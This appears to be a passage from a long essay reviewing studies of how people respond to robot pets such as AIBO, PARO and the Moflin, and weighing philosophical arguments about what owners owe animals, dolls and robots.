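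Children also differ in how much they like a robot. The same review describes work by Ribi and colleagues in which children aged three to six initiated contact with AIBO more often than with a live dog. But 30.5 per cent refused contact with AIBO, compared with 18.2 per cent with the dog. The average time children spent with each would not show that AIBO attracted some children more than the dog did and put others off completely.

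*Clinicians' Perspectives on the Use of Robotic Dogs in Therapy* reports Barber and colleagues' finding that children enjoyed a live dog and a robotic one about equally, but reported more positive emotions after playing with the robot. Children who attributed more life or emotion to the robot enjoyed it more. Believing that a robot has feelings may make it more fun, or having fun with it may make children more likely to say that it has feelings.

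### Barbie, Furby and a hamster

In about 1999, Freedom Baird, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that a Furby said "Me scared" when she held it upside down. She knew that this was only a sensor detecting which way up the toy was, but she felt uncomfortable enough to turn it back. She proposed testing how long people would hold a doll, a Furby and a gerbil upside down before they felt uncomfortable.

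In a studio test, the American radio programme Radiolab (2011) had about half a dozen children hold a Barbie, a Furby and a hamster upside down. The children held Barbie for about five minutes and stopped because their arms were tired. They held the Furby for about a minute and the hamster for eight seconds on average.

This was a demonstration, not an experiment. Very few children took part, they took the objects in the same order, and the presenters talked to them throughout. The hamster also wriggled and might have been hurt in a fall, so the children had good reason to put it down quickly whatever they thought about its feelings. The Furby was noisy, and one girl, Luisa, asked it to be quiet just before she turned it the right way up.

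The presenters concluded that the children had treated the Furby more like a gerbil than a Barbie. This is true if we compare the differences in holding time in seconds, but the ratios are less clear. The children held the Furby seven or eight times as long as the hamster, and the Barbie at least five times as long as the Furby. They stopped holding the Barbie only because their arms got tired, so the second ratio could have been higher, and we can't tell by ratio which of the two the Furby was closer to.

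Luisa's comments afterwards are more informative than the times. She said she hadn't wanted the Furby to be scared and that she felt guilty. "It's a toy and all that, but still," she said. When a presenter asked whether the Furby felt the way she did when she was scared, she said yes, then no, then yes, then that she wasn't sure. Another child described having two thoughts at once, one of which was that it was just a toy.

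Some of this probably comes from children's uncertainty about machines, but adults can feel guilty too. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes Genie Boutchia, who owned three AIBOs. She felt guilty because Lila, the oldest model, got less playtime than the others, and guiltier when a buyer offered $850 for Lila. She decided not to sell, though she said she knew AIBOs had no feelings and that Lila couldn't care less.

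Few owners seem to go further than Boutchia. Kahn and Friedman also examined what AIBO owners wrote in an online forum, and the same article reports that fewer than 10 per cent of those who discussed their feelings indicated that their robot had rights or could be blamed for anything. The low figure is surprising because people who join a forum about AIBO are likely to be fonder of it than most owners. But the researchers could count only what people wrote, and some may have believed that their robot had rights without mentioning it.

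Baird's test would be more useful if the children were given the three objects in random order, and if some children held a Furby with its speaker disconnected. That would show whether they were responding to the cry or just to the face and fur.

### A seal with its motors off

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) made this kind of comparison with PARO in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, the largest trial of a robot pet discussed here. They studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. A computer assigned whole homes, rather than individual residents, to one of three groups. In nine homes, residents had a PARO for fifteen minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten others, they had the same sessions with a "plush toy", a PARO with its robotic features disabled. The remaining nine homes carried on as usual.

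The toy and the robot looked and felt alike, and each weighed about as much as a newborn baby. A research assistant followed a set script when handing over the seal, then let the resident do anything with it, so the assistant's company could not explain any benefit. The researchers scored videos for signs of engagement, mood and agitation.

Over the ten weeks, PARO did better than the disabled seal only on engagement. The figures in brackets are effect sizes, which compare a difference with how much people vary. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

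| | PARO against the disabled seal | PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More with PARO (0.61) | Not applicable |
| Talking | More with PARO (0.29) | Not applicable |
| Other engaged behaviour | No significant difference | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | More with PARO (0.20) |
| Neutral expression | No significant difference | Less with PARO (0.18) |
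| Agitation on video | No significant difference | Less with PARO (0.12) |
| Agitation as rated by care staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When the researchers compared PARO directly with the disabled seal, they found no significant difference in pleasure over the ten weeks. The row on pleasure shows that only PARO did better than usual care, but this doesn't mean that PARO gave more pleasure than the disabled seal.

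In the first week, the PARO group's average pleasure score rose by about 6.2 points during a session, while the score of the group with the disabled seal rose by 0.7. By the tenth week the gains were 2.7 and 1.5. Residents also looked at both seals less as time went on, though they still looked at PARO more than twice as much as at the disabled one. PARO's movement seems to have kept holding residents' attention after much of the pleasure it gave them had faded.

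PARO may also have had a drawback. Residents given PARO showed more anger than the usual-care group in the first and fifth weeks, and more than the group given the disabled seal in the fifth week. Only a few residents were involved, and the videos suggested that they weren't angry with the seal. Some disliked having their activity interrupted, some objected when other residents kept handling PARO, and some were angry when an assistant took it away.

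Five weeks after the sessions ended, hardly any effect remained. Many staff in the trial also completed only some of their agitation ratings, or none. Each video coder worked on only one group, so that they wouldn't know about the others. The coders for one group may therefore have been more generous than those for another, although tests showed very close agreement between coders.

Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that PARO shouldn't replace staff time. They didn't measure whether residents thought the robot seal or the toy seal was alive. PARO's movements may make residents more likely to think it is alive, but a resident who looks at it and talks to it may not believe this, since people also talk to dolls.

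### Visits with a dog, a seal or a toy cat

In *Therapeutic effects of dog visits in nursing homes for the elderly* (2016), Karen Thodberg of Aarhus University and her colleagues randomly assigned 100 nursing home residents to visits from a person who brought a live dog, a PARO or a soft toy cat. The residents lived in four homes and had a median age of 85.5. The visits took place twice a week for six weeks.

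Residents touched, looked at and talked to the dog and the robot seal more than the toy cat, though the dog held their attention better than the seal over the six weeks. The robot also engaged people more than the toy in Moyle's study, but the comparison here is looser because a seal and a cat differ in more than whether they are robotic. Some residents may just have found a seal more unusual.

With all three animals, residents with greater cognitive impairment paid more attention to the animal and less to the visitor. People who find conversation difficult may find it easier to be with an animal, even a toy one. This is not good evidence that the most impaired residents thought the toy cat was real, although some may have.

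Supporters of robot pets are most likely to mention an earlier study by Marian Banks and her colleagues, because the robot seemed to do as well as the dog. ABC News' *Study* (2008) reports that residents of care homes in St Louis received weekly half-hour visits for eight weeks from either the robot dog AIBO or Sparky, a nine-year-old mongrel. A third group had no visits. Visits from either dog reduced loneliness, as measured by a questionnaire. Residents grew attached to both dogs, and most told Sparky their life stories, but they took about a week longer to warm to AIBO.

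The study was small, and accounts of it differ. ABC News reports 38 residents in three homes, while *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing of residents in care homes?* lists 42 residents in one home and classes the trial as non-randomised. Either way, each group had only about a dozen people. A study this small can easily miss a real difference between a robot and a dog, so its finding that they did about equally well is weak evidence that they are equally good.

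In Fox News' *Study dogs robots cheer elderly*, Sara Kiesler, a specialist in how people interact with computers, raised the more basic objection that the residents may have felt less lonely because a person had come into the room. According to ABC News, Banks delivered the dogs without interacting with the residents, but the control group didn't get even those visits. Kiesler suggested comparing AIBO with a visitor who brought a stuffed animal, or just a candy bar.

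One of the results supports her objection. Banks and her colleagues found that how attached residents became didn't predict how much less lonely they felt, and concluded that attachment hadn't reduced the loneliness. Residents also scored AIBO as highly as Sparky for general attachment, but lower on questions about animal rights and welfare. People can evidently be fond of a robot and still think they owe it less than they owe an animal.

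Later work partly answers Kiesler. *Animal-Assisted Therapy in Dementia*, a review, describes a study by Schuurmans and colleagues in which some residents saw only the handler, without a dog or robot. Both the dog and the robot produced more engagement than the handler alone, and the dog led to more social interaction than the robot. The study doesn't show that the robot made anyone less lonely.

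The evidence on loneliness and depression is less encouraging for robots. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* combined Banks's results with those of a PARO trial. Each study had found a significant fall in loneliness, but the combined estimate was compatible with anything from a large fall to a slight rise. *From Dogs to Robots*, which compares treatments for depression in older adults across many trials, estimated that robot pets reduce depression, but the effect was not statistically significant.

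### Hormones and brain waves

*Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots* (Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compared how nineteen female students aged 18 to 29 responded to dogs and to AIBO, a robot dog. Each student spent twelve sessions with a Labrador over one month and twelve with the current model of AIBO over another, in random order. To look for differences the students might not report, the researchers tested their urine before and after interactions for oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Oxytocin rose with the dogs and fell with AIBO. The students also said they were more attached to the dogs and rated them better companions.

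This is fairly strong evidence that a dog is easier to bond with in a month than AIBO, at least for young women at an American university. The sample was small. Klumpe and colleagues also didn't include a plush dog or a session alone, so there is no way to tell whether AIBO lowered oxytocin or whether oxytocin would have fallen anyway during an hour or so in a laboratory stall. The dogs were also warm and the robots weren't, which may matter a good deal to someone stroking them.

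A month may also be too short. Klumpe and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who had lived with a companion robot for more than two months had higher oxytocin levels than people without one. They suspect that familiarity alone might explain this. People who choose to live with a robot may also have been different to begin with. *Designing Man’s New Best Friend* notes that some long-time AIBO owners have repaired their robots repeatedly and held funerals for those beyond repair. Students are unlikely to become that attached in twelve sessions.

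In *Neural signature of human–dog interactions*, Carbone, Martin-Grieder and Hediger (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 29 healthy adults while they touched a dog, a robotic replica dog and a pot plant for five minutes each. Each person did this three times, a week apart. The replica had fur, a simulated heartbeat and a bark, and it responded to touch.

Alpha brain waves at the back of the head were weakest with the real dog, stronger with the replica and strongest with the plant. Carbone and colleagues interpret weaker alpha waves there as a sign of greater attention. Over the left side of the forehead, alpha waves were similar with the dog and the plant but stronger with the replica. Beta and theta waves were also sometimes stronger with the replica, and the researchers suggest that this reflects people working out what to make of an ambiguous object.

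They may be right, but they started without specific hypotheses and compared seven frequency bands at ten places on the scalp. With so many comparisons, some differences are likely to appear by chance. The trial's main measure, a pattern of brain activity used as an index of motivation, had shown no difference between the dog, the replica and the plant. The participants also knew which was which, so the recordings may partly reflect what they thought of each one and not just how it behaved.

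### Measuring the person

In all of these studies, the researchers measured people, recording what children said, how often residents looked at a seal, and how much oxytocin was in a student's urine. The robot affected these results only through its appearance, feel and behaviour. If Moyle and colleagues had fitted PARO with a different circuit that produced the same movements and sounds, the residents would have had no reason to respond differently.

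How people respond to a robot doesn't establish whether it has needs. If treating a robot as though it needed affection proved that it did, the plush dog would have needs too, since two-thirds of the preschoolers' answers credited it with a mind. Nor does a weaker bond prove that a robot has no needs. Klumpe's students bonded less with AIBO than with a Labrador, but most people would also bond less with a rat than with a Labrador, even though rats can feel pain.

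The results do matter to the dispute about whether carers are deluded, because they show that affection, protectiveness and guilt are poor guides to belief. The preschoolers said much the same things about AIBO and the plush dog but treated them very differently, and Boutchia felt guilty towards a machine that she said couldn't care less. Sparrow's inference of hidden beliefs from the way owners love their robots is therefore weak. To find out whether an owner is deluded, researchers have to ask her, preferably in several ways, or see whether she makes choices that only a mistaken belief would explain.

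Asking people what they think a robot is has been easier with children and healthy adults than with people who have dementia, who may not be able to answer and are the most likely to be mistaken. Based on Moyle's trial, care home residents will probably look at a moving robotic seal more than a still one, but the trial doesn't show how many of them think they are looking after an animal.

To find out whether a dog needs company, a researcher could leave it alone and watch for howling, loss of appetite or a rise in stress hormones. She would also have independent reasons to think that dogs can suffer. If she left AIBO, Sony's robot dog, alone, she would see only what Sony had programmed it to do.

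## What we owe a pet, a doll and a robot

Before going away for two weeks, Peter puts his late mother's doll in a drawer, switches off his Moflin, and shuts the dog in the kitchen with plenty of water but no food. When he gets back, the doll is unchanged and the Moflin starts up as usual. The dog is alive but painfully thin and can barely stand.

Peter has wronged the dog but not the doll or the Moflin, since nothing went badly for either of them while he was away. He could still have wronged a person through them. If the doll belonged to his niece and he had promised to keep it on her bed, he has let her down. If he had borrowed the Moflin and left it to rust in a damp shed, he would owe its owner a new one, just as he would if he had ruined a borrowed umbrella.

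Few people would dispute these verdicts, but explaining why they are right is harder. Some of the reasons philosophers have given for treating dogs well also apply to robots.

### What the dog's needs bring with them

In his 2002 paper, Sparrow argues that people can be kind or cruel to animals only because animals have needs. If a dog didn't need food and didn't really suffer without it, leaving it unfed wouldn't be cruel and taking special care over its meals wouldn't be kind. He also observes that robot pets don't interfere with holidays, because their owners can turn them off. On his view, Peter's treatment of the Moflin wasn't even minor neglect.

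Sparrow doesn't separate needing from suffering, but a dog can have an unmet need without suffering. If a vet had given the dog a drug that took away its hunger and discomfort, Peter would still have harmed the dog by bringing it close to death. Kindness can also go beyond meeting needs, since a dog can enjoy a second biscuit it doesn't need. So it would be more accurate to say that people can be kind or cruel to a dog because its life can go better or worse for it, and unmet needs are the most urgent way it can go worse. This correction doesn't strengthen the case for the Moflin, which gets nothing out of treats either.

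Sparrow thinks cruelty to animals is often worse than similar treatment of people because animals depend on us, can't protest and are often entirely in our power. Peter's dog couldn't open a tin or ring a neighbour, and didn't know when Peter would be back. Peter has even more power over the Moflin, which he can stop and restart with a button, but he can't use that power to hurt it.

The dog's needs also give Peter duties that he can't suspend. He can hand them over to a neighbour or a kennel, but somebody has to feed the dog every day, and if the kennel closes, he is responsible again. The Moflin's off button doesn't explain why he has no such duties to it. The original Tamagotchi had no off switch, and Peter would have wronged nobody by ignoring its signals for care and letting it die in the drawer next to the doll.

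Some of Peter's duties to the dog are legal. In Britain and many other countries, the authorities can prosecute an owner who starves a dog. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, points out that laws against animal abuse also apply to people's own animals. Peter may not beat his own dog, even though he may smash the windows of his own car. These laws usually rest on the view that animals are sentient, so the law protects a Moflin only as property, and not from its owner.

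Because the dog needs walks, it and Peter have got soaked together in the same park hundreds of times. Sparrow thinks companionship requires this kind of shared experience. He adds that some of the best stories about pets are about their misdeeds, such as eating the sugar figurines off a wedding cake. But a creature that can share a walk can also be miserable alone. Unlike the Moflin, which experienced none of the fortnight, the dog lived through all fourteen days in the kitchen.

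Sparrow thinks a pet's value affects which virtues its owner can show. Going back into a burning house for a pet may be courageous, but doing so for a bank book is foolhardy. Going back for a Moflin seems closer to going back for the bank book. Darling, in *Do we love robots more than animals?*, mentions reports of soldiers who risked their lives to save the robots they worked with, and she thinks such people's first instinct is to be kind. She may be right about the instinct even if the soldiers made a terrible mistake.

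### Breeding animals to depend on us

Peter's dog was helpless partly because people have, over many generations, bred dogs that live in houses and wait to be fed. Darling writes that people have "designed" some pets to look and act in appealing ways, using some of the same principles they will use to design robots. A pug's flat face and large eyes appeal to many owners, but the flat face also leaves many pugs struggling to breathe. Casio could give its robot Moflin a wheeze to appeal to customers without making Moflin any worse off.

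One advantage of robots is that unreliable owners can buy them instead of animals they would neglect. Sparrow's list of robots' attractions includes clean floors and children without scratches, but omits this advantage. One might conclude that people should look after the dogs that already exist, stop breeding more, and buy robots instead. This wouldn't wrong the dogs that were never bred, because they would never exist.

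But dependence isn't bad in itself. Babies are more dependent than dogs, and most do well because somebody meets their needs. A healthy mongrel with a conscientious owner probably has a good life. The pug is a harder case because good care can't give it a normal airway. So the argument counts strongly against breeding animals whose bodies make them suffer, and less strongly against keeping pets.

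It also makes Peter's conduct look worse. If people deliberately create a creature that can't manage without them, its dependence is hardly a reason for them to owe it less. Someone who travels as often as Peter, and is as careless, ought to have a Moflin instead of a dog, because he would then have fewer responsibilities to neglect.

### Kant's dog

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, would have agreed that Peter acted wrongly but denied that he wronged the dog. Kant thought we have duties only to beings that can govern themselves by reason. He accepted that dogs can feel, but not that they can reason. In his lectures on ethics, he discusses a man who shoots his dog because it has grown too old to work. Kant says the man fails in no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men."

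Philosophers call this an indirect duty because it concerns the dog, but the man owes it to other people or to himself. Flattery reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that if we regularly treat animals badly, we become more likely to treat people badly. The second is that we ought to avoid doing things that have this effect. It follows that we ought to avoid treating animals badly.

This isn't a convincing account of what Peter did to the dog. He was on a beach while it starved, so he never had to harden himself to its whining. If he had died on the way home, he couldn't have gone on to be harsh to anyone, but what he did to the dog would have been just as bad. A follower of Kant can say that Peter must already have been callous to leave the dog without food. But ignoring a dog's hunger is callous only if the hunger ought to matter to you, and Kant's argument doesn't explain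 why it should, apart from the effects on people. At best, Kant gives an additional reason for feeding the dog and leaves out the main one.

The argument may work better for robots, because in their case there is no main reason for it to leave out. Darling extended it to robots, and Flattery quotes her statement of its logic: "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons." His own version replaces animals with "sentient-like" robots, which look and behave as if they could feel. Treating such a robot badly means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status.

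Some critics object that the comparison fails because animals suffer and robots don't. Flattery replies that Kant based his argument for sparing animals on how people respond to signs of suffering, not on the suffering itself, and that a robot can display those signs.

Sweeney has a better objection. We believe a dog yelps because it is in pain, but we don't believe this of a robot, so someone who gets used to ignoring a robot's cries needn't get used to ignoring creatures she thinks are in pain. Flattery answers that people's moral reactions depend more on what they see and hear than on what they believe. He cites a workshop in which Darling gave people Pleos to play with for about forty-five minutes and then told them to destroy the robots. They all refused, although they believed the Pleos felt nothing. Flattery argues that regularly suppressing such reactions might weaken them, and that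 people rely on them when dealing with one another.

The workshop supports only part of this answer. It shows that people can feel reluctant to hurt a robot without believing that it can be hurt, but it doesn't show that overcoming this reluctance would change how they treat other people. Surgeons have to overcome a strong reluctance to cut into people, and they don't generally become violent. They seem to learn when the reluctance is useful, and a person who regularly handles robots might learn the same.

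Even if Flattery is right, Peter did nothing wrong to the Moflin. A switched-off robot shows no distress, so he had no reaction to suppress. If he had left it on, it might have squeaked in an empty room for a few hours, which wouldn't have affected his character either. The argument applies better to someone who sits next to a whimpering robot every evening and trains himself not to care.

### Whether dolls are covered too

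A doll in a drawer gives even fewer signs of feeling than a robot on a shelf. Flattery is concerned with people's involuntary reactions to things that seem sentient, which he distinguishes from the voluntary pretending that lets people keep rocks as pets. Most doll play is voluntary in this way. It would be silly to conclude that the preschoolers who squashed and threw a plush dog were becoming cruel.

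But some dolls do provoke involuntary reactions. Many adults would hesitate to swing a lifelike baby doll by its foot, particularly one with a weighted head that lolls like a newborn's. If a man had to overcome that reluctance every night to beat the doll, the indirect argument would apply to him about as well as to a man who beat a robot. So the argument covers dolls to the extent that they set off the same reactions as living things. Few dolls do this as strongly as a robot that cries out when somebody hits it.

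Coeckelbergh reaches a similar conclusion in his work on what he calls indirect moral standing. He proposes four conditions, any one of which is enough to give a robot such standing:

- Other people would regard someone who harmed it as a bad or dangerous person.
- Somebody is attached to it.
- It is a partner in play or work that is worth continuing.
- Its user seriously doubts whether it is a mere thing.

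He accepts that a teddy bear can meet such conditions, but thinks an interactive robot bear, which he calls "Teddy Bear 2.0", is likely to meet them more fully.

This isn't obviously true of attachment. Peter's niece might adore the doll much more than he adores his Moflin, and if she adores it, he has a good reason not to throw it away. That reason comes from her feelings, so it is a little misleading to say that the doll has acquired any kind of standing. Peter owes it to her not to throw the doll away, just as he would with a favourite blanket.

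The condition about doubt would apply if Peter lay awake on holiday wondering whether the Moflin minded being off. Coeckelbergh recommends caution in such cases because people have been badly wrong about who matters before, and another mistake could do serious harm. But he also allows other people to question whether the doubt is justified. Peter can find out that Casio doesn't claim the Moflin has feelings and that nothing in how it works suggests it does, and he then has no more reason to be cautious with it than with his alarm clock.

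### What evidence the argument needs

The indirect argument for robots depends on the factual claim that treating them badly makes people more likely to treat other people badly. Flattery says he knows of no study that shows this. Research on violent video games, the obvious comparison, is inconclusive. He cites a review by the American Psychological Association that found violent games are associated with more aggression and less empathy, but nobody has firmly established that they lead to real violence.

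Flattery prefers a comparison with cruelty to animals because robots, like animals, have bodies. Researchers have found that people who are violent towards animals are more likely to be violent towards people. This may be because some people lack empathy and mistreat both. Darling's findings about robots could have the same explanation. According to Darling, empathic people are more likely to be kind to robots, animals and humans, while less empathic people don't care very much about anyone or anything. We would expect this if people's characters affected how they treated robots, whether or not that treatment also changed their characters.

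A proper test would have to assign people at random. One group could spend several weeks mistreating a robot that whimpered, while another did the same to a robot that didn't react. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether any effect came from ignoring signs of distress or just from smashing things. They would then need to observe how both groups treated people, preferably months later and without telling the participants the purpose. It would be unethical to wait for participants to commit assault, but researchers could measure, for instance, how patient they were with a slow stranger.

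The size of the effect would matter too. *Flattery* considers the objection that drinking and stressful jobs also make people treat others worse, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them. A small effect might justify advising people not to torment their robots, but not a law against it.

If the effect is large, the argument for protecting robot pets may also be an argument for making them less lifelike. Flattery argues that if lifelike robots endanger people's characters, the simplest remedy is to make fewer of them or to make them seem less sentient. For the Moflin, that could mean Casio removing its squeak. He proposes this remedy as a default principle that good reasons could outweigh, such as a robot's usefulness in health care. Telling owners that the robot is a machine wouldn't be enough, because on his account the reactions occur even in people who know this.

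### Vice without virtue

Sparrow thinks the dispute about whether fantasies affect behaviour is so entrenched that it is better not to rely on the claim that they do. He argues in his 2020 paper that cruelty to a robot can be a vice because of what it reveals about a person, even if it never leads them to hurt anyone. One of his examples is a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is always polite to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Many people would call this racist without knowing how he treated his neighbours.

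Yet Sparrow doesn't think that someone who pats and cuddles a robot dog every day deserves any praise. Besides his point about practical wisdom, he argues that a failed attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a failed attempt to help isn't nearly as good as helping. If the attempt to help was hopeless from the start, we may doubt that the person really wanted to help. On this view, someone can be cruel to a robot even though it can't be hurt, but treating it kindly hardly counts as kindness because it can't benefit.

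If Peter had asked a neighbour to stroke the Moflin every day but forgotten about the dog, Sparrow would be right that this wasn't kind, because Peter would have arranged care for a machine that had no use for it and left an animal to starve. But Peter might have put the dog in a good kennel and asked the neighbour to stroke the Moflin because he hated to think of it alone, though he knew this was silly. That would seem to reveal something about him, and possibly something nice. Sparrow concedes that kindness to a robot is "some evidence of a kind disposition".

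Sparrow had no survey data on how many people shared his intuitions. In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) asked 146 American adults to judge descriptions of people's conduct towards robots, which ranged over ten levels from very wrong to very good. Each participant read four descriptions at a single level and rated how virtuous the person in each was, then how permissible the conduct was. On a scale from one to ten, the published virtue scores average about 3.1 for the worst conduct and 7.9 for the best, almost equally far from the midpoint of 5.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

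The study's results call for caution, partly because participants answered its three questions about permissibility inconsistently. The answers had a reliability score of 0.288, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Wang and colleagues plotted virtue against those answers and took the symmetry of the best-fitting curve, a cubic, as evidence against Sparrow. But every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point, which needn't be the point where praise turns into blame, so the averages are better evidence than the curve. Besides kindness, good conduct in the study included temperance, one of the four virtues the researchers described. Their definition discourages excessive attachment to robots, so some participants may have been praising restraint that Sparrow would praise too. Sparrow was also mainly arguing about how people should judge, which no survey can settle.

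Coeckelbergh objects that if people do notice vice more readily than virtue, perhaps they ought to praise kindness more. He also argues that vice requires knowledge of the world just as virtue does, because people can't be deliberately cruel without knowing what they are doing. In a well-known video, an engineer kicked Spot, a four-legged robot, to show that it could keep its balance. Many viewers felt sorry for Spot, but if the engineer wasn't cruel, that is partly because he understood what he was kicking and why. So knowing what a robot is can excuse apparent cruelty as well as discredit apparent kindness.

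Sparrow could answer that the engineer didn't enjoy the idea of hurting a dog, whereas a cruel person would. That is a fair reply, but if someone who kicks a robot because he enjoys imagining a dog in pain has a nasty streak, then someone who strokes it because she enjoys imagining a contented dog has a pleasant one. Both are responding to an imaginary dog, so it is hard to see why this should discredit only the person who strokes the robot.

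Coeckelbergh also suggests that people might practise kindness on robots so as to be kinder to people later. A medical student who is gentle with a dummy isn't being kind to it, but she may be learning to be gentle with patients, and she doesn't need any false beliefs about the dummy to do so. Whether practising on robots makes people kinder is another factual question, but anyone who believes that cruelty to robots spreads to people should also take seriously the possibility that kindness does.

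Sparrow's intuition may have a simpler explanation. Most people are gentle with a robot that seems to suffer, as Darling's workshop suggests, so gentleness tells us little about any one of them. A person who gleefully smashed his Pleo would stand out. If this is right, the asymmetry isn't peculiar to robots. We also learn much more about a man when he throws soup at a waiter than when he thanks one.

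Kindness that is unusual or takes sacrifice should then reveal more about someone, and it does when it is shown to a person or a dog. When it is shown to a robot, it mostly looks foolish, as it would if Peter cut short his holiday to keep the Moflin company. Kindness to a robot is therefore usually either too easy to reveal much or too demanding to be sensible, and Sparrow is nearly right that it earns no praise.

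### Whether relationships create moral standing

Coeckelbergh and the philosopher David Gunkel object to deciding what we owe something by first asking what it is. According to Flattery, they argue that philosophers disagree about which properties give a being moral status and what words such as "consciousness" mean, and that nobody can be certain which beings have these properties. They propose that a thing's moral standing comes from how we relate to it. If Peter has named his Moflin, talks to it and introduces it to visitors, it is already more to him than an appliance, partly because of how he talks about it.

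This is a plausible description of how people behave. Darling notes that some communities eat cows but are appalled at the idea of eating horses, and she thinks relationships and emotions have done more for animals than ethical theories have. But she doesn't conclude that relationships are what ought to count. She hopes that seeing how readily people care about machines will embarrass them into treating animals better, because animals can feel, while robots "suffer no differently from a kitchen blender".

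The main objection is that relationships are often missing where they are most needed. Suppose Peter adores the Moflin but never liked the dog, which he inherited from his mother along with the doll. If standing depended on how he related to each, the Moflin would have more than the dog. But his indifference to the dog doesn't excuse starving it, and is itself one of his faults. On that view, a stray that nobody has ever met would also have no standing at all. A relationship can also be wrong in itself, as it was when slave owners related to the people they enslaved as property.

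Defenders of the relational view can reply that one man's feelings don't settle the matter, because relationships involve a whole society and its accumulated experience. Coeckelbergh denies that every view is acceptable. He points out that people have learned to respect dogs much more than Kant and his contemporaries did. Our own confident judgements about which beings matter may also be wrong, so he recommends keeping them open to question.

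That is good advice, but it is hard to say what people learned if not facts about dogs, such as how much they can suffer. If people had only started relating to dogs differently, they would have changed their attitudes without learning anything. The difficulty of being certain about other minds also doesn't make the dog's needs as doubtful as the Moflin's. Peter can't prove that the dog was hungry, but he has overwhelming reason to believe it.

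Relationships do affect what Peter owes. Other dogs in the town were probably hungry that fortnight, but he had no special duty to feed them. He had a special duty to feed his own dog because he had taken it in and locked the door. That is why feeding it was his job and not his neighbour's, but somebody had to do it because the dog was hungry.

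## Whether being needed by a robot is good for people

Feeding a dog benefits the person as well as the dog. A widow with a dog has a reason to get up in the morning and to be home by six. If she moves into a care home that doesn't allow animals, she loses both the dog and the job of looking after it. From then on, nearly everyone she deals with is there to look after her. Some engineers think looking after a robot could partly replace looking after the dog.

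They assume that people do better when something depends on them. Many of the people who might benefit most can't keep an animal because they have an allergy, their landlord doesn't allow pets, or their memory is failing. A robot's lack of real needs is an advantage for a forgetful owner, though the authenticity objection treats it as a defect.

The assumption sounds like common sense, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

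### Plants on the fourth floor

The best-known study is *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing home residents were frail partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and they ran an experiment in one home. On one floor, residents heard a talk about their responsibility for themselves, could make some choices of their own, and each had a plant to look after. On another floor, the talk stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff looked after the plants.

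According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the home was in Hamden, Connecticut, and the fourth floor was randomly chosen to get the talk about responsibility, while the second floor got the other talk. Three weeks later, average happiness had risen from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fallen from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but the figures cover only 45 people, and the database gives the non-response rate as 51 per cent. Langer and Rodin also found that the fourth-floor residents had become more alert and active.

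Both floors had plants, so having a plant in the room can't explain the difference. But the residents who looked after their plants had also heard the encouraging talk and made more choices. They may have cheered up because the person in charge had told them that their lives were still their own. To isolate the effect of caring, Langer and Rodin would have had to vary only who watered the plants. They weren't trying to do this, since they included the plants to reinforce the talk.

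The two floors may also have differed in ways unrelated to the experiment. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, suggests that one may have had more sunshine or nicer staff. If Langer and Rodin had assigned residents individually, chance would have tended to even out such differences, but it can't do that with only two floors.

The study owes much of its fame to a follow-up eighteen months later, which reported that fewer of the residents who had looked after their plants had died. A year after publishing the follow-up, the researchers corrected its test statistic from z = 3.14 to z = 1.73. If the treatment had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the original statistic implied, in either direction, in about one in 600 studies. For the corrected statistic, the figure is about one in twelve, which is above the usual cutoff of one in twenty.

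The correction calls the result "only marginally significant". Hall concludes that there was no effect on mortality, which goes too far for so small a study, but the study is no longer good evidence that watering a plant helps people live longer. Few readers seem to have noticed the correction. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports that the psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the plant study and only six of the correction.

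In a later experiment, described in World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, some of the forty residents of an Ohio nursing home heard a talk about making their own decisions and took charge of a bird feeder outside their window. Others heard that the staff were responsible for their happiness, and a third group heard nothing. Residents with feeders rated themselves much happier afterwards (5.42, up from 4.07), while the other groups hardly changed. But by the staff's ratings, the residents who had heard nothing improved slightly more than those with feeders. Everyone with a feeder had also heard the talk, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of caring either.

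The surgeon Atul Gawande describes a bolder attempt in *Being Mortal*. The doctor Bill Thomas filled a nursing home with plants and animals. Prescriptions per resident fell to half the number at a comparison home, and deaths fell by 15 per cent. Thomas attributed this to "the fundamental human need for a reason to live". He may have been right, but birds and dogs also make a home more interesting, even for residents who don't look after them. In a later evaluation of a home run on Thomas's principles, staff described clear benefits, but most standard indicators of residents' health and functioning did not change significantly.

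Exercise is another possible explanation. Tim Mullaney, who wrote the McKnight's article, had been house-sitting for a dog, a cat and some plants. He noticed that he was walking twice a day, bending to water the plants and chasing the cat out of the bushes. Coyne thinks this kind of activity could explain why some residents do better with plants or pets. If so, much of the benefit would disappear with a Moflin, which its owner can look after while sitting down. Mullaney suspected that he would miss the animals' company more than the walks.

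### Robots that need a hand

Babyloid is a Japanese robot baby designed for older people to look after. It does no chores. When it fusses, somebody holds it and calms it down. The roboticist Michio Okada builds what he calls weak robots, which can't do their jobs without help. One is a wheeled rubbish bin that can find litter but can't pick it up, so it totters over to people and waits for them to do it.

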